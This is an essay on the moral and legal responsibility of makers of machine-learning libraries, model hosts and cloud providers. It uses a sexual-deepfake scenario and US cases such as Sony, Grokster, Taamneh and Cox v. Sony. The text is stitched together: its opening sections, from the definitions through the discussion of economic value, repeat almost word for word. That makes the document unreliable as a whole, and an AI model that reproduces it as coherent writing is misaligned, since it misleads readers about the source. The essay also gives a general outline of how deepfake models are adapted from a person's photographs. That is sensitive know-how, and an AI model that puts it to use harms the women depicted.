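# How far responsibility extends to makers of general-purpose machine-learning libraries and infrastructure

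## What libraries and infrastructure do, and what responsibility for them means

A machine-learning library is a collection of ready-made code that programmers use to build, train and run models, which are programs that learn patterns from data. Almost every AI system relies on such libraries, on websites that store code and models, and on companies that rent out computers. These libraries and services count as general-purpose infrastructure when they support any kind of machine learning rather than a single application. Their makers are the people, volunteer projects and companies that write, maintain, host or operate them.

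Much of the software is open source, which *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) defines as having a licence that allows anyone to study, use, copy, modify and redistribute the code. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan and Vincent, 2025) calls openness both a cultural and a technical norm in machine learning and points to NumPy, a free library for arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

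A tool that helps with any machine-learning task will also help with harmful ones, so people call it dual-use. If someone uses it to injure another person, hardly anyone doubts that the user is responsible, but people disagree about the responsibility of its makers. Some hold that makers are responsible only for misuse they intend, and others that they are responsible for harm they can foresee and prevent. Some would divide responsibility among everyone who builds a shared tool, and others would let governments decide who may use the tools at all. How plausible each view sounds depends a good deal on the tool.

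### The layers

PyTorch, a numerical framework that began at Facebook, multiplies large arrays of numbers and automatically calculates how to change each of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to reduce the model's errors. A compiler, such as Google's XLA, then translates those operations into efficient instructions for a particular chip. In an online summary of Max Langenkamp's master's research at MIT, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell present this as a chain of dependence from the framework to the compiler, a shared format for describing models, and the chip.

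Large models do not fit on one processor, so distributed-training code such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed splits the work among many processors and coordinates them. After training, serving software such as Nvidia's Triton Inference Server loads the finished model and answers requests from many users at once. Agent frameworks such as LangChain add another layer, connecting a language model to tools like a search engine or a database so that it can carry out a task in several steps.

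All of these are downloadable components that users run on their own machines. The last two layers are hosted services, which the maker runs for its customers. Hugging Face is a code- and model-hosting site that by July 2026 held over 2.9 million models and nearly a million datasets, according to AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. It also offers "Spaces", demonstrations that let people run a model in a web browser without installing anything. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services rent out processors. One company can work at several levels. Hugging Face, for example, also writes Transformers, a widely used free library for running and adapting models.

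### One case, layer by layer

Suppose someone has twenty photographs of a woman they know and wants sexual images of her. Ding et al. (2026) classify such images as a form of image-based sexual abuse. They list psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to the victims, some of whom withdraw from online life for fear of harassment.

The user begins with an image model that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and adapts it to her face. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers beside it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that this takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they counted 34,439 adapted models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024,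 with almost 15 million downloads. Of some 2,000 deepfake models they labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

PyTorch's developers supplied the arithmetic that the training required. They knew nothing of this user, who copied the software without having to contact them. Inspecting the arithmetic would have told them little about its purpose, because the operations that fit a model to one woman's face would equally fit it to cows, the example Hawkins and colleagues use to explain the technique. Code written to refuse such uses would have little to detect them by, and the user could delete it because the software is open source. XLA's developers are in the same position, one step further removed.

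DeepSpeed plays little part, because the adaptation runs on a single graphics card. Libraries like it matter earlier, when a company trains the original model. The user might use serving software to open the tool to friends or paying customers, or an agent framework to automate collecting photographs or handling orders. Either could make the abuse faster or larger. If the user runs this software on a private machine, its makers see no more of the abuse than PyTorch's developers do.

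The answers are different for the hosting site. Hugging Face may have stored the original model, and may store the adapted one if the user uploads it. Its content policy forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, and it can delete a file or close an account. Yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake variants of the two model families there in December 2024. Civitai, where they found 1,884, had a looser rule. It banned suggestive depictions of real people but did not clearly ban models of them, so an uploader could stay within the wording by keeping the sample pictures decent. Sites do seem able to enforce their rules when they want to, since Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built for child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models on Hugging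 Face for making pornography of female celebrities. Their file names made their purpose clear, so a host could have learned of them without close inspection.

The host plays a larger part when it offers Spaces, because they supply ready-made tools as well as storage, and the user may not need to adapt a model at all. AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site the same plain six-word request to undress a woman, and seven did so, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and recorded what people asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The project's summary puts the share of requests targeting a minor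 at 6.7%, while *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note from the same organisation, gives up to 4.5% of queries; the two probably use different totals. These percentages come from a handful of test Spaces and do not measure what people do across the whole site.

On 30 July 2026, two days after the findings came out, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, received them in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so the company could hardly claim not to know about them. The letter repeated the results of the researchers' review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which 3% showed evidence of moderating their output and none moderated the prompts or pictures that users put in.

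A user without a suitable graphics card can rent one from a cloud provider, which then knows the account, the payment and the amount of computing, but usually doesn't see the pictures. The provider can close the account if someone complains. Other companies supply the services needed to publish the pictures on a website. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Lancaster University and Dartmouth College checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 38 sites devoted entirely to sexual deepfakes. Cloudflare appeared most often among the hosting providers, Google among the suppliers of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail among the email services. None of these services is a machine-learning product, but a site devoted entirely to sexual deepfakes is easier to judge than the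 use of a rented processor, and each company could withdraw its service from such a site.

### Generality, distance and control

PyTorch is useful to people who misuse it because it is useful to everyone. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) identifies three effects of a whole field sharing its tools. The research drew on interviews with 23 people who work in machine learning, and Langenkamp's (2022) thesis of the same title also used records of contributions to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. First, shared software standardised the work. Several frameworks competed in 2016, but by 2022 every interviewee used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and PyTorch alone accounted for 62% of the publicly available code that accompanied research papers. Second, it made experiments quicker and some new kinds of model conceivable. Third, it created communities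 in which users became contributors and sometimes employees.

Langenkamp also estimated that the software produced at least $100 of economic value for each dollar invested in it, or $30 billion in 2022. A ratio that large must depend on assumptions about what people would have done without the software, so I trust the finding that value exceeded investment more than the size of the ratio.

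## What libraries and infrastructure do, and what responsibility for them means

A machine-learning library is ready-made code that programmers use to build, train and run models, which are programs that learn patterns from data. Almost all AI systems depend on such libraries and on the services around them, which include websites that store code and models and companies that rent out computers. These libraries and services count as general-purpose infrastructure when they support any kind of machine learning rather than a single application. Their makers are the people, volunteer projects and companies that write, maintain, host or operate them.

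Much of the software is open source, which Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, defines as having a licence that allows anyone to study, use, copy, modify and redistribute the code. Tan and Vincent (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call openness both a cultural and a technical norm in machine learning and point to NumPy, a free library for arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

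A tool that helps with any machine-learning task will also help with harmful ones, which makes it dual-use. Hardly anyone doubts that a person who uses such a tool to injure someone is responsible, but people disagree about how far its makers are responsible too. Some hold that makers are responsible only for misuse they intend, and others that they are responsible for harm they can foresee and prevent. Some would spread responsibility over everyone who builds a shared tool, and others would let governments decide who may use it at all. How plausible each view seems depends a good deal on the tool in question.

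### The layers

A numerical framework such as PyTorch, which began at Facebook, multiplies large arrays of numbers and automatically works out how to change each of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so that the model makes smaller errors. A compiler, such as Google's XLA, then translates those operations into efficient instructions for a particular chip. In an online summary of Max Langenkamp's master's research at MIT, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell draw this as a chain of dependence that runs from the framework to the compiler, then to a shared format for describing models, and finally to the chip.

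Large models do not fit on one processor, so distributed-training code such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed splits the work among many processors and synchronizes them. After training, serving software such as Nvidia's Triton Inference Server loads the finished model and answers requests from many users at once. On top of this, agent frameworks such as LangChain connect a language model to tools like a search engine or a database, so that the model can carry out a task in several steps.

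All of these are components that users download and run on their own machines. The last two layers are hosted services, which the maker runs for its customers. Hugging Face is a site that hosts code and models. By July 2026 it held over 2.9 million models and nearly a million datasets, according to AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. It also offers "Spaces", demonstrations that let people run a model in a web browser without installing anything. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services rent out processors. One company can work at several levels. Hugging Face, for example, also writes Transformers, a very widely used free library for running and adapting models.

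### One case, layer by layer

Suppose someone has twenty photographs of a woman they know and wants sexual images of her. Ding et al. (2026) classify such images as image-based sexual abuse. They list psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to victims, some of whom withdraw from online life for fear of harassment.

To make a deepfake of a woman, a user starts with an image model that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and adapts it to her face. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers beside it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that this takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, 34,439 adapted models carried the tag "Celebrity" by the end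 of 2024, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The researchers hand-labelled some 2,000 deepfake models, meaning models that depict an identifiable person, and 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

PyTorch's developers supplied the arithmetic that training requires. They knew nothing of this user, who copied the software without having to contact them. Inspecting the arithmetic would have told them little, because the same operations can fit a model to one woman's face or to cows, the example Hawkins and colleagues use to explain this kind of adaptation. Code written to refuse such training would therefore have little to detect it by, and the user could delete that code because the software is open source. XLA's developers are in the same position, one step further removed from the user.

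DeepSpeed plays little part because the adaptation runs on a single GPU. Libraries like it matter earlier, when a company trains the original model. The user might add serving software to open the tool to friends or paying customers, or an agent framework to automate collecting photographs or handling orders. Either could make the abuse faster or larger. If the user runs the software on a private machine, its makers see no more of the abuse than PyTorch's developers do.

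The answers are different for a hosting site. Hugging Face may have stored the original model, and may store the adapted one if the user uploads it. Its content policy forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, and it can delete files or close accounts. Yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux there in December 2024. They found 1,884 on Civitai, whose looser rule banned suggestive depictions of real people but did not clearly ban models of them, so an uploader could stay within the wording by keeping the sample pictures decent. Enforcement does seem possible where a site wants it, since Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornography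 of female celebrities. Their file names made the purpose clear, so the host could learn of them without close inspection.

A Hugging Face Space supplies a ready-made tool, so users may not need to adapt a model at all, and the host plays a larger part than when it only stores a model. AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site the same plain six-word request to undress a woman, and seven complied, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and recorded what people asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The share of requests that targeted minors is less certain. The project's summary gives 6.7%, while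 *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note from the same organisation, gives up to 4.5%, probably because the two use different totals. All these requests went to a few test Spaces, so they do not measure what people do across the whole site.

The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) presented the findings to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in a letter dated 30 July 2026, so the company could hardly claim ignorance of them after that. The findings included a review of nearly 500 Spaces, of which 3% showed evidence of moderating their output and none moderated the prompts or images that users submitted.

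Finally, a user without a suitable graphics card can rent one in the cloud. The provider then knows the account, the payment and the amount of computing, though usually not the pictures, and it can close the account if someone complains. Other companies supply the services needed to publish the pictures on a website. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Lancaster University and Dartmouth College checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 38 sites devoted entirely to sexual deepfakes. Cloudflare was the most common hosting provider, Google the most common supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail the most common email service. These services are not machine-learning products, but a site devoted entirely to deepfakes is easier to judge than the use of a rented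 processor, and each company could withdraw its service from such a site.

### Generality, distance and control

PyTorch is useful to people who misuse it because it is useful to everyone. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) studied what happens when a whole field shares its tools. The research used interviews with 23 people who work in machine learning and, in Langenkamp's (2022) thesis of the same title, records of contributions to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. One effect was standardisation. Several frameworks competed in 2016, but by 2022 every interviewee used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and PyTorch alone accounted for 62% of the publicly available code that accompanied research papers. Shared software also made experiments quicker, made some new kinds of model conceivable, and created communities in which users became contributors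 and sometimes employees. Langenkamp estimated the return at $100 or more of economic value for each dollar invested, or $30 billion in 2022. A ratio that large must depend on assumptions about what people would have done without the software, so the finding that the benefits exceed the investment is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that good tools draw researchers towards deep learning, the family of methods that PyTorch supports. A PyTorch user can usually solve a problem with one web search, while FastDownward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning (another branch of AI), takes some skill even to install. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to separate this effect from how well deep learning works. If they are even partly right, framework makers influence what people build, although they have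 almost no influence on whom a given user hurts. Tools also vary in how general they are. A script that only fits image models to faces is far narrower than PyTorch, and restricting it would burden other users far less.

A maker's distance from a harm depends on how many other people make free choices between the maker's work and the harm. In supply-chain terms, upstream makers supply parts that downstream developers and users build on. Between PyTorch and the woman in the photographs are the company that trained the image model, whoever wrote the adaptation script, perhaps a host, and the user. Distant makers can still influence what happens downstream. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the design choices of those who train a base model affect the products that others later adapt from it. But distance limits what makers can see. Scholars have called the point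 beyond which a company cannot see past the partners it has contracts with the "accountability horizon". The difficulty of assigning responsibility when so many people contributed is called the "many hands" problem.

The layers differ most in how much control makers keep after release. The maker of a downloadable component decides what to publish but has no control over the copies afterwards, while the maker of a hosted service can monitor, limit or cut off its customers for as long as they use it. How much power this gives a maker depends on how many companies hold it. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for information on 36 model providers, covering each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from over 13,000 documents who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. After cleaning, the map held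 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. Of the 50 entries the researchers checked by hand, 45 matched their sources in every respect, one gave the wrong status for a deal, and four had sources that could not be checked.

The best-connected tenth of companies held 80% of the ties between companies. The share was 85.5% for computing and hardware and 84.6% for models, against 71.1% for data. In computing and hardware, 740 companies appear, but ties are as concentrated as if 18 companies held equal shares. Concentration rose over the period even as more companies joined. Google had the most ties in which one organisation supplies another, with 426, ahead of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Hugging Face came ninth with 140. Acquisitions may concentrate ties further. Axios reported in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that Nvidia said in September 2026 it would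 buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal would join two of the twelve best-connected organisations on the map.

These figures count reported ties regardless of the money involved, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting them by revenue would show more concentration. The search also started from large model providers, including Hugging Face, and relied on public documents, mostly in English. Engineers install PyTorch without signing an agreement or attracting news coverage, so the map is a better guide to dependence on clouds and hosts than to dependence on free libraries. For the hosted layers, it suggests fairly clearly that a few companies could stop a lot of misuse, and that a customer one of them cuts off by mistake may have few alternatives.

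### Kinds of responsibility

The case is one of misuse, the harmful use of a tool that works as designed. PyTorch multiplied its arrays correctly and the image model drew what the user wanted. Harm can also come from a defect, as when a compiler error causes a medical program to miss tumours, and few people would excuse a maker who knew of such an error and kept quiet. The distinction is less clear for Spaces, because someone who thinks a public image editor ought to refuse to undress strangers will call the missing refusal a design defect.

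Moral and legal responsibility also differ. A volunteer who helps a stranger fix a script plainly aimed at a classmate does wrong whether or not a law covers it, and a host can break a law on paperwork without wronging anyone. Sharing non-consensual sexual images is illegal in both the United States and Britain, as Transformer notes, but that leaves open whether the companies whose software or servers helped are also liable. Stan reported in July 2026 that the European Union was close to banning apps that undress people, and that AI Forensics thought the ban would miss the tools on Hugging Face.

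A maker can have a duty to prevent future harm without deserving blame for past harm. Whether Hugging Face is to blame for images made in 2024 depends on what it knew or should have known then, while its duty now depends more on what it can do. Bouchaud and Faddoul point out that a filter for explicit pictures is not enough, because people also make such pictures with consent. A detector has to check whether the person in the uploaded photograph is still recognisable in the result. A company that runs the tool can compare the two pictures, but PyTorch's developers never see them.

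A harm is foreseeable when a reasonable person in the maker's place would have expected harm of that kind, even if not the particular victim, culprit or date. Courts have their own tests, but under this plain definition even makers far upstream of a harm can often foresee it. PyTorch has millions of recorded downloads, so a developer working on it in 2026 can expect that somebody is using it to make sexual images of a real person. Anyone who thinks that developer is not answerable needs a reason other than unforeseeability.

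## The view that makers answer only for misuse they intend

One such reason is that the developer never meant anyone to come to harm. On this view, makers share responsibility for misuse only when they intend it, either by building a tool for a harmful purpose or by encouraging people to use an ordinary tool for harm. Makers are not responsible just because they know some users will do harm or fail to stop it. People who hold this view think that the person who made sexual images of a woman wronged her gravely, but that PyTorch's developers did not wrong her.

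### Why intention might be the dividing line

The user freely chose to commit the abuse, picking the woman, collecting her photographs, fitting a model to her face and asking for the images. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that the search for a harm's cause usually ends at a free and deliberate act by someone who meant the harm. Suppose a smoker's cigarette sets fire to some bracken, and just as the flames are dying a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the stranger burnt down the forest, although it would still be standing without the cigarette. PyTorch's developers seem less to blame than the smoker, who was at least careless.

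A maker who knows only that somebody has installed a general tool doesn't know what that person will do with it. If one PyTorch user in 10,000 made sexual deepfakes, to use an invented figure, the developers would know only that a new user had a one in 10,000 chance of being one of them, and they could have known that before the person installed it. In *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, compares such programs to pens. People will write horrible things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but Stallman thinks a pen maker must not have the power to control what they write. He thinks the same of text editors, compilers and operating-system kernels, though he accepts that developers may leave out a feature that lends itself to something they disapprove of.

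Withdrawing PyTorch would not have protected the woman either. TensorFlow and JAX do the same arithmetic, and anyone who already has a copy of PyTorch can keep running it and pass it on.

Screening users would mostly burden the lawful ones. To refuse abusers, a project like PyTorch would have to ask millions of users who they are and what they plan to do, and then rely on their answers. A hospital researcher would answer honestly and wait for approval, while an abuser would lie or get a copy elsewhere. Some who hold this view add that published code is speech protected by the US Constitution. A US Justice Department official took a similar position in 2025 on developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent.

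### Freedom 0 and the "direct path"

Free-software licences put part of this view into practice. The Free Software Foundation, the charity that Stallman set up, lists four essential freedoms for a program's users. The first, freedom 0, is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. The Foundation explains that the user's purpose matters, not the developer's. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences, has a similar rule in its Open Source Definition. A licence must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, or discriminate against persons or groups.

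If PyTorch's developers added a line to their licence forbidding the use of PyTorch to make sexual images of real people, the library would no longer count as open source, however reasonable the line. The present licence requires people who redistribute the code to keep the copyright notice, disclaims any warranty, and does not restrict what people use the code for.

These definitions establish less about responsibility than people sometimes suppose. The Open Source Initiative says it wrote its rule on fields of use mainly to prevent licences that exclude commercial users, which has little to do with abuse. Both definitions concern what a licence may forbid, so a developer can still refuse to write a feature, turn away a request for help or delete a file from a server. A person who breaks the law against sharing sexual images would probably ignore a licence too, so leaving out the restriction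 does victims little harm.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without a completed checklist. In the 2026 version, it asks authors whether they have discussed the harm their work could do, and expects them to disclose "a direct path to any negative applications" (NeurIPS, 2026). Someone who improves the quality of generative models might mention deepfakes. But authors need not mention more remote harms, such as "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" letting people train deepfake models faster.

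In the deepfake case, that line exempts PyTorch's optimisation code but not an image model like Stable Diffusion. Low-rank adaptation is harder to place because it works on any subject but also makes it quick to fit a model to one woman's face.

NeurIPS distinguishes harms by how direct they are, which is not quite the same as asking what authors intend. Researchers who improve an image generator rarely want deepfakes, but they should still mention them. The consequences are mild, because authors only have to disclose the harm, and answering "no" with a good justification does not normally lead to rejection. NeurIPS asks more of people who release models with a high risk of misuse, who must say whether they have put safeguards such as access restrictions in place. It isn't clear whether an honest oversight counts as a lapse, because NeurIPS asks authors on its guidelines web page to mention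 a direct path to harm if they see one, while the template refers to whether there is one. NeurIPS (2026) also asks contributors in its handbook to consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could use their technology to hurt others, including by misuse, and makes no exception for generic algorithms. The conference therefore gives the intent view some support on optimisers but little beyond them.

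### Video recorders and file sharing

American judges have dealt with similar questions for more than a century under secondary liability, which is legal liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. In copyright, this history begins with a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The law professor Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Kalem Company made the 15-minute film without the publisher's permission and sold copies to dealers, and theatre owners then showed it to paying audiences. In 1911 the Supreme Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised the film for that use. The justices contrasted this with the sale of liquor, where merely knowing or supposing that a buyer plans to do something unlawful with the drink is not enough to implicate the seller.

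In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film studios sued Sony because buyers of its Betamax home video recorder were recording films and programmes from television. Sony won by five votes to four. The majority borrowed a rule from patent law about staple articles of commerce, meaning ordinary goods with many uses. Under this rule, the seller is not liable for a buyer's infringement if the article is capable of substantial uses that do not infringe. The recorder had two such uses. Some copyright holders, among them the major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, were happy for people to record their broadcasts and watch them later. The majority also held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use even when the copyright holder objected. In reaching its decision, the majority weighed copyright holders' need for effective protection against everyone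 else's freedom to trade in things that have little to do with copying.

*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people swap files directly between their computers. Its distributors, Grokster and StreamCast, kept no central index of users' music, unlike Napster, an earlier service that a court order had forced to close. They therefore had no control over the software once they had distributed it, much like the makers of a downloadable library. A lower court had excused both companies because people could also use the software lawfully. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that anyone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement. Actively encouraging others to use a tool for a wrong is called inducement.

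Several facts were evidence of that aim. Both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, and neither had tried to build a filter. Both sold advertising that brought in more money the more people used the software, and most of that use was infringing. The justices said that neither the missing filter nor knowledge that people were infringing would have been enough by itself.

### Terrorist attacks and gun smuggling

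Outside copyright, courts usually ask whether a supplier aided and abetted a wrong. Two recent cases gave suppliers of ordinary goods and services strong protection.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on 1 January 2017, when a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue those who knowingly give substantial help. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had recommended its material to users, and had removed too little of it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, their algorithms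 matched content to users regardless of what it was, and they had no general legal duty to expel wrongdoers. He compared them to suppliers of mobile phones and email.

The justices did not make this protection absolute. To be liable, a supplier who knew little must have given a great deal of help, and one who gave little help must have known a great deal. Thomas also allowed that someone who provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group, might be liable. He cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company. The company had supplied a small-town doctor with morphine in quantities far beyond normal practice, and encouraged large orders with discounts after officials warned it about such sales.

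In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that smugglers buy in the United States and take to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse unless they knowingly break a law on gun sales. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers had done so by aiding illegal sales: they supplied dealers known to sell to traffickers, declined to control those dealers, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the suppliers. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers helped with, and that most of them sold to distributors rather than directly to the dealers in question. The Court regarded doing too little about bad dealers as indifference, not assistance, and noted that the guns' designs also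 appealed to many law-abiding customers.

A gun is much more dangerous than a numerical library, so if a gun maker can know in general that some of its guns are sold illegally without becoming an accomplice, it would be strange to treat PyTorch's developers more harshly. The comparison is limited, though, because Congress has passed a law to protect gun makers but none to protect makers of machine-learning tools.

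### Cox v. Sony

The fullest recent statement of the intent view is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access. During 2013 and 2014, record labels sent it more than 163,000 notices, each linking an infringement to a subscriber's internet address. Cox had a 13-step procedure that began with polite warnings and ended with closing the account. In two years it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The labels, including Sony, sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

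An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The judges reasoned that Cox knew which accounts were at fault and kept serving them for the revenue. They applied a test that lower courts had used for over fifty years, under which people are liable if they know of an infringement and materially contribute to it.

All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that result, with Justice Thomas writing for seven of them. Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. Copyright holders can prove that intention "only if the party induced the infringement or the provided service is tailored" to it. Inducement requires specific acts that actively encourage infringement, as Grokster's marketing had. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial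 or commercially significant lawful use, a test from the Betamax case. Cox met neither condition, because it had discouraged infringement, however feebly, and people use the internet for many other things.

The majority reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that Congress usually writes such liability into a statute when it wants it, as it has for patents. It therefore declined to go beyond the two kinds of liability that the Court had already recognised. The labels pointed to a 1998 law that protects online services if they meet certain conditions, including a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. They argued that this protection would be pointless if knowledge could never make a service liable. Thomas answered that the law only creates a defence and does not make anybody liable.

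Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought earlier cases left room for a third basis for liability, ordinary aiding and abetting, which the majority ruled out. Under that doctrine, a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is certain or nearly certain to follow. She thought Cox still wasn't liable because each infringement notice identified an internet connection rather than a person. After three notices about a family home, Cox could expect more infringement from that address without knowing who in the household was responsible, or whether a neighbour was using the wifi. Identifying the infringer was even harder at universities, hospitals, military bases and the regional providers that resell Cox's service to thousands of customers. Sotomayor also warned that the ruling left providers with little reason to act on what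 they learned about their users.

Ochoa would have preferred her approach and criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony sold a video recorder and had no more to do with the buyer, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers. Ochoa thinks the majority did not address the hard question of what a provider should do after it learns that a specific customer is breaking the law.

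### The Cox tests and the deepfake

None of these Supreme Court cases concerns machine learning, and they come from different bodies of law. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* are about copyright, *Taamneh* is about a terrorism statute, and *Smith & Wesson* is about a statute that shields one industry. Trademark law is stricter. Since 1982 a manufacturer has been liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark, and Ochoa notes that this is almost the rule the Court rejected in *Cox*. Even in copyright, vicarious liability requires no intention. It falls on someone who has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Cox avoided it because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online.

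A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake will rarely have a copyright claim against a toolmaker, so the two tests in *Cox* apply to her case only by analogy. Replacing "infringement" with "abuse" in those tests still shows what the intent view implies.

On this view, the makers of PyTorch and XLA are not responsible for misuse, because they present their software as tools for machine learning in general and nearly everything people do with it is lawful. The same reasoning covers DeepSpeed, Triton Inference Server and LangChain, even when a user relies on them to serve images to paying customers or handle the orders. It also covers an adaptation script that will fit a model to any subject. The script's author would be responsible for adding instructions for undressing a classmate, which would be inducement, or for writing a program whose only function is to gather someone's photographs and produce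 nudes of them, which would be tailored to abuse.

People who upload models to Hugging Face or Civitai are in a different position from the sites. An uploader who names a file to offer pornography of a particular actress is advertising the abuse and supplying something with hardly any other use. Hugging Face stores models of every kind and resembles Cox, the internet provider, which also had a policy against abuse and enforced it unevenly. Congress's July 2026 letter informed Hugging Face of the abuse, but under *Cox* knowing about misuse is not enough to make a company liable for it.

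Spaces are the most awkward case for this view. AI Forensics' figures imply that about 60% of all requests to its test Spaces were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Even that record would not show that a Space is tailored to abuse under the *Cox* test, which concerns what a service is capable of, because an image editor can also remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. Hugging Face's failure to require filters would not count against it by itself either. On these tests, a company could run a popular image editor, know that most requests were abusive, do nothing, and avoid liability, provided it never encouraged them. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt that intention is all that matters.

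On this view, cloud providers and web hosts also aren't responsible for misuse they don't intend. Renting out a processor closely resembles selling an internet connection, and a complaint about a customer resembles one of the 163,000 notices. Cloudflare could even keep serving a site it knew contained only sexual deepfakes, because web hosting in general has many lawful uses.

Much depends, however, on whether one tests the whole service or only the part that helped with the misuse. A lawsuit against Nvidia has already raised this question about its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. According to the writers who sued, the framework came with scripts that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a public dataset of about 196,640 books and other material that included their work. In a brief filed nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) argued for the intent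 view. It said that the framework had many lawful uses, from speech recognition to analysing biological molecules, that customers had to modify a script to switch on the download, and that the writers did not allege that any customer had used it to fetch The Pile. The company warned that if the writers were right, people who make "cloud platforms, compilers, or data tools" could be liable merely because somebody misused them.

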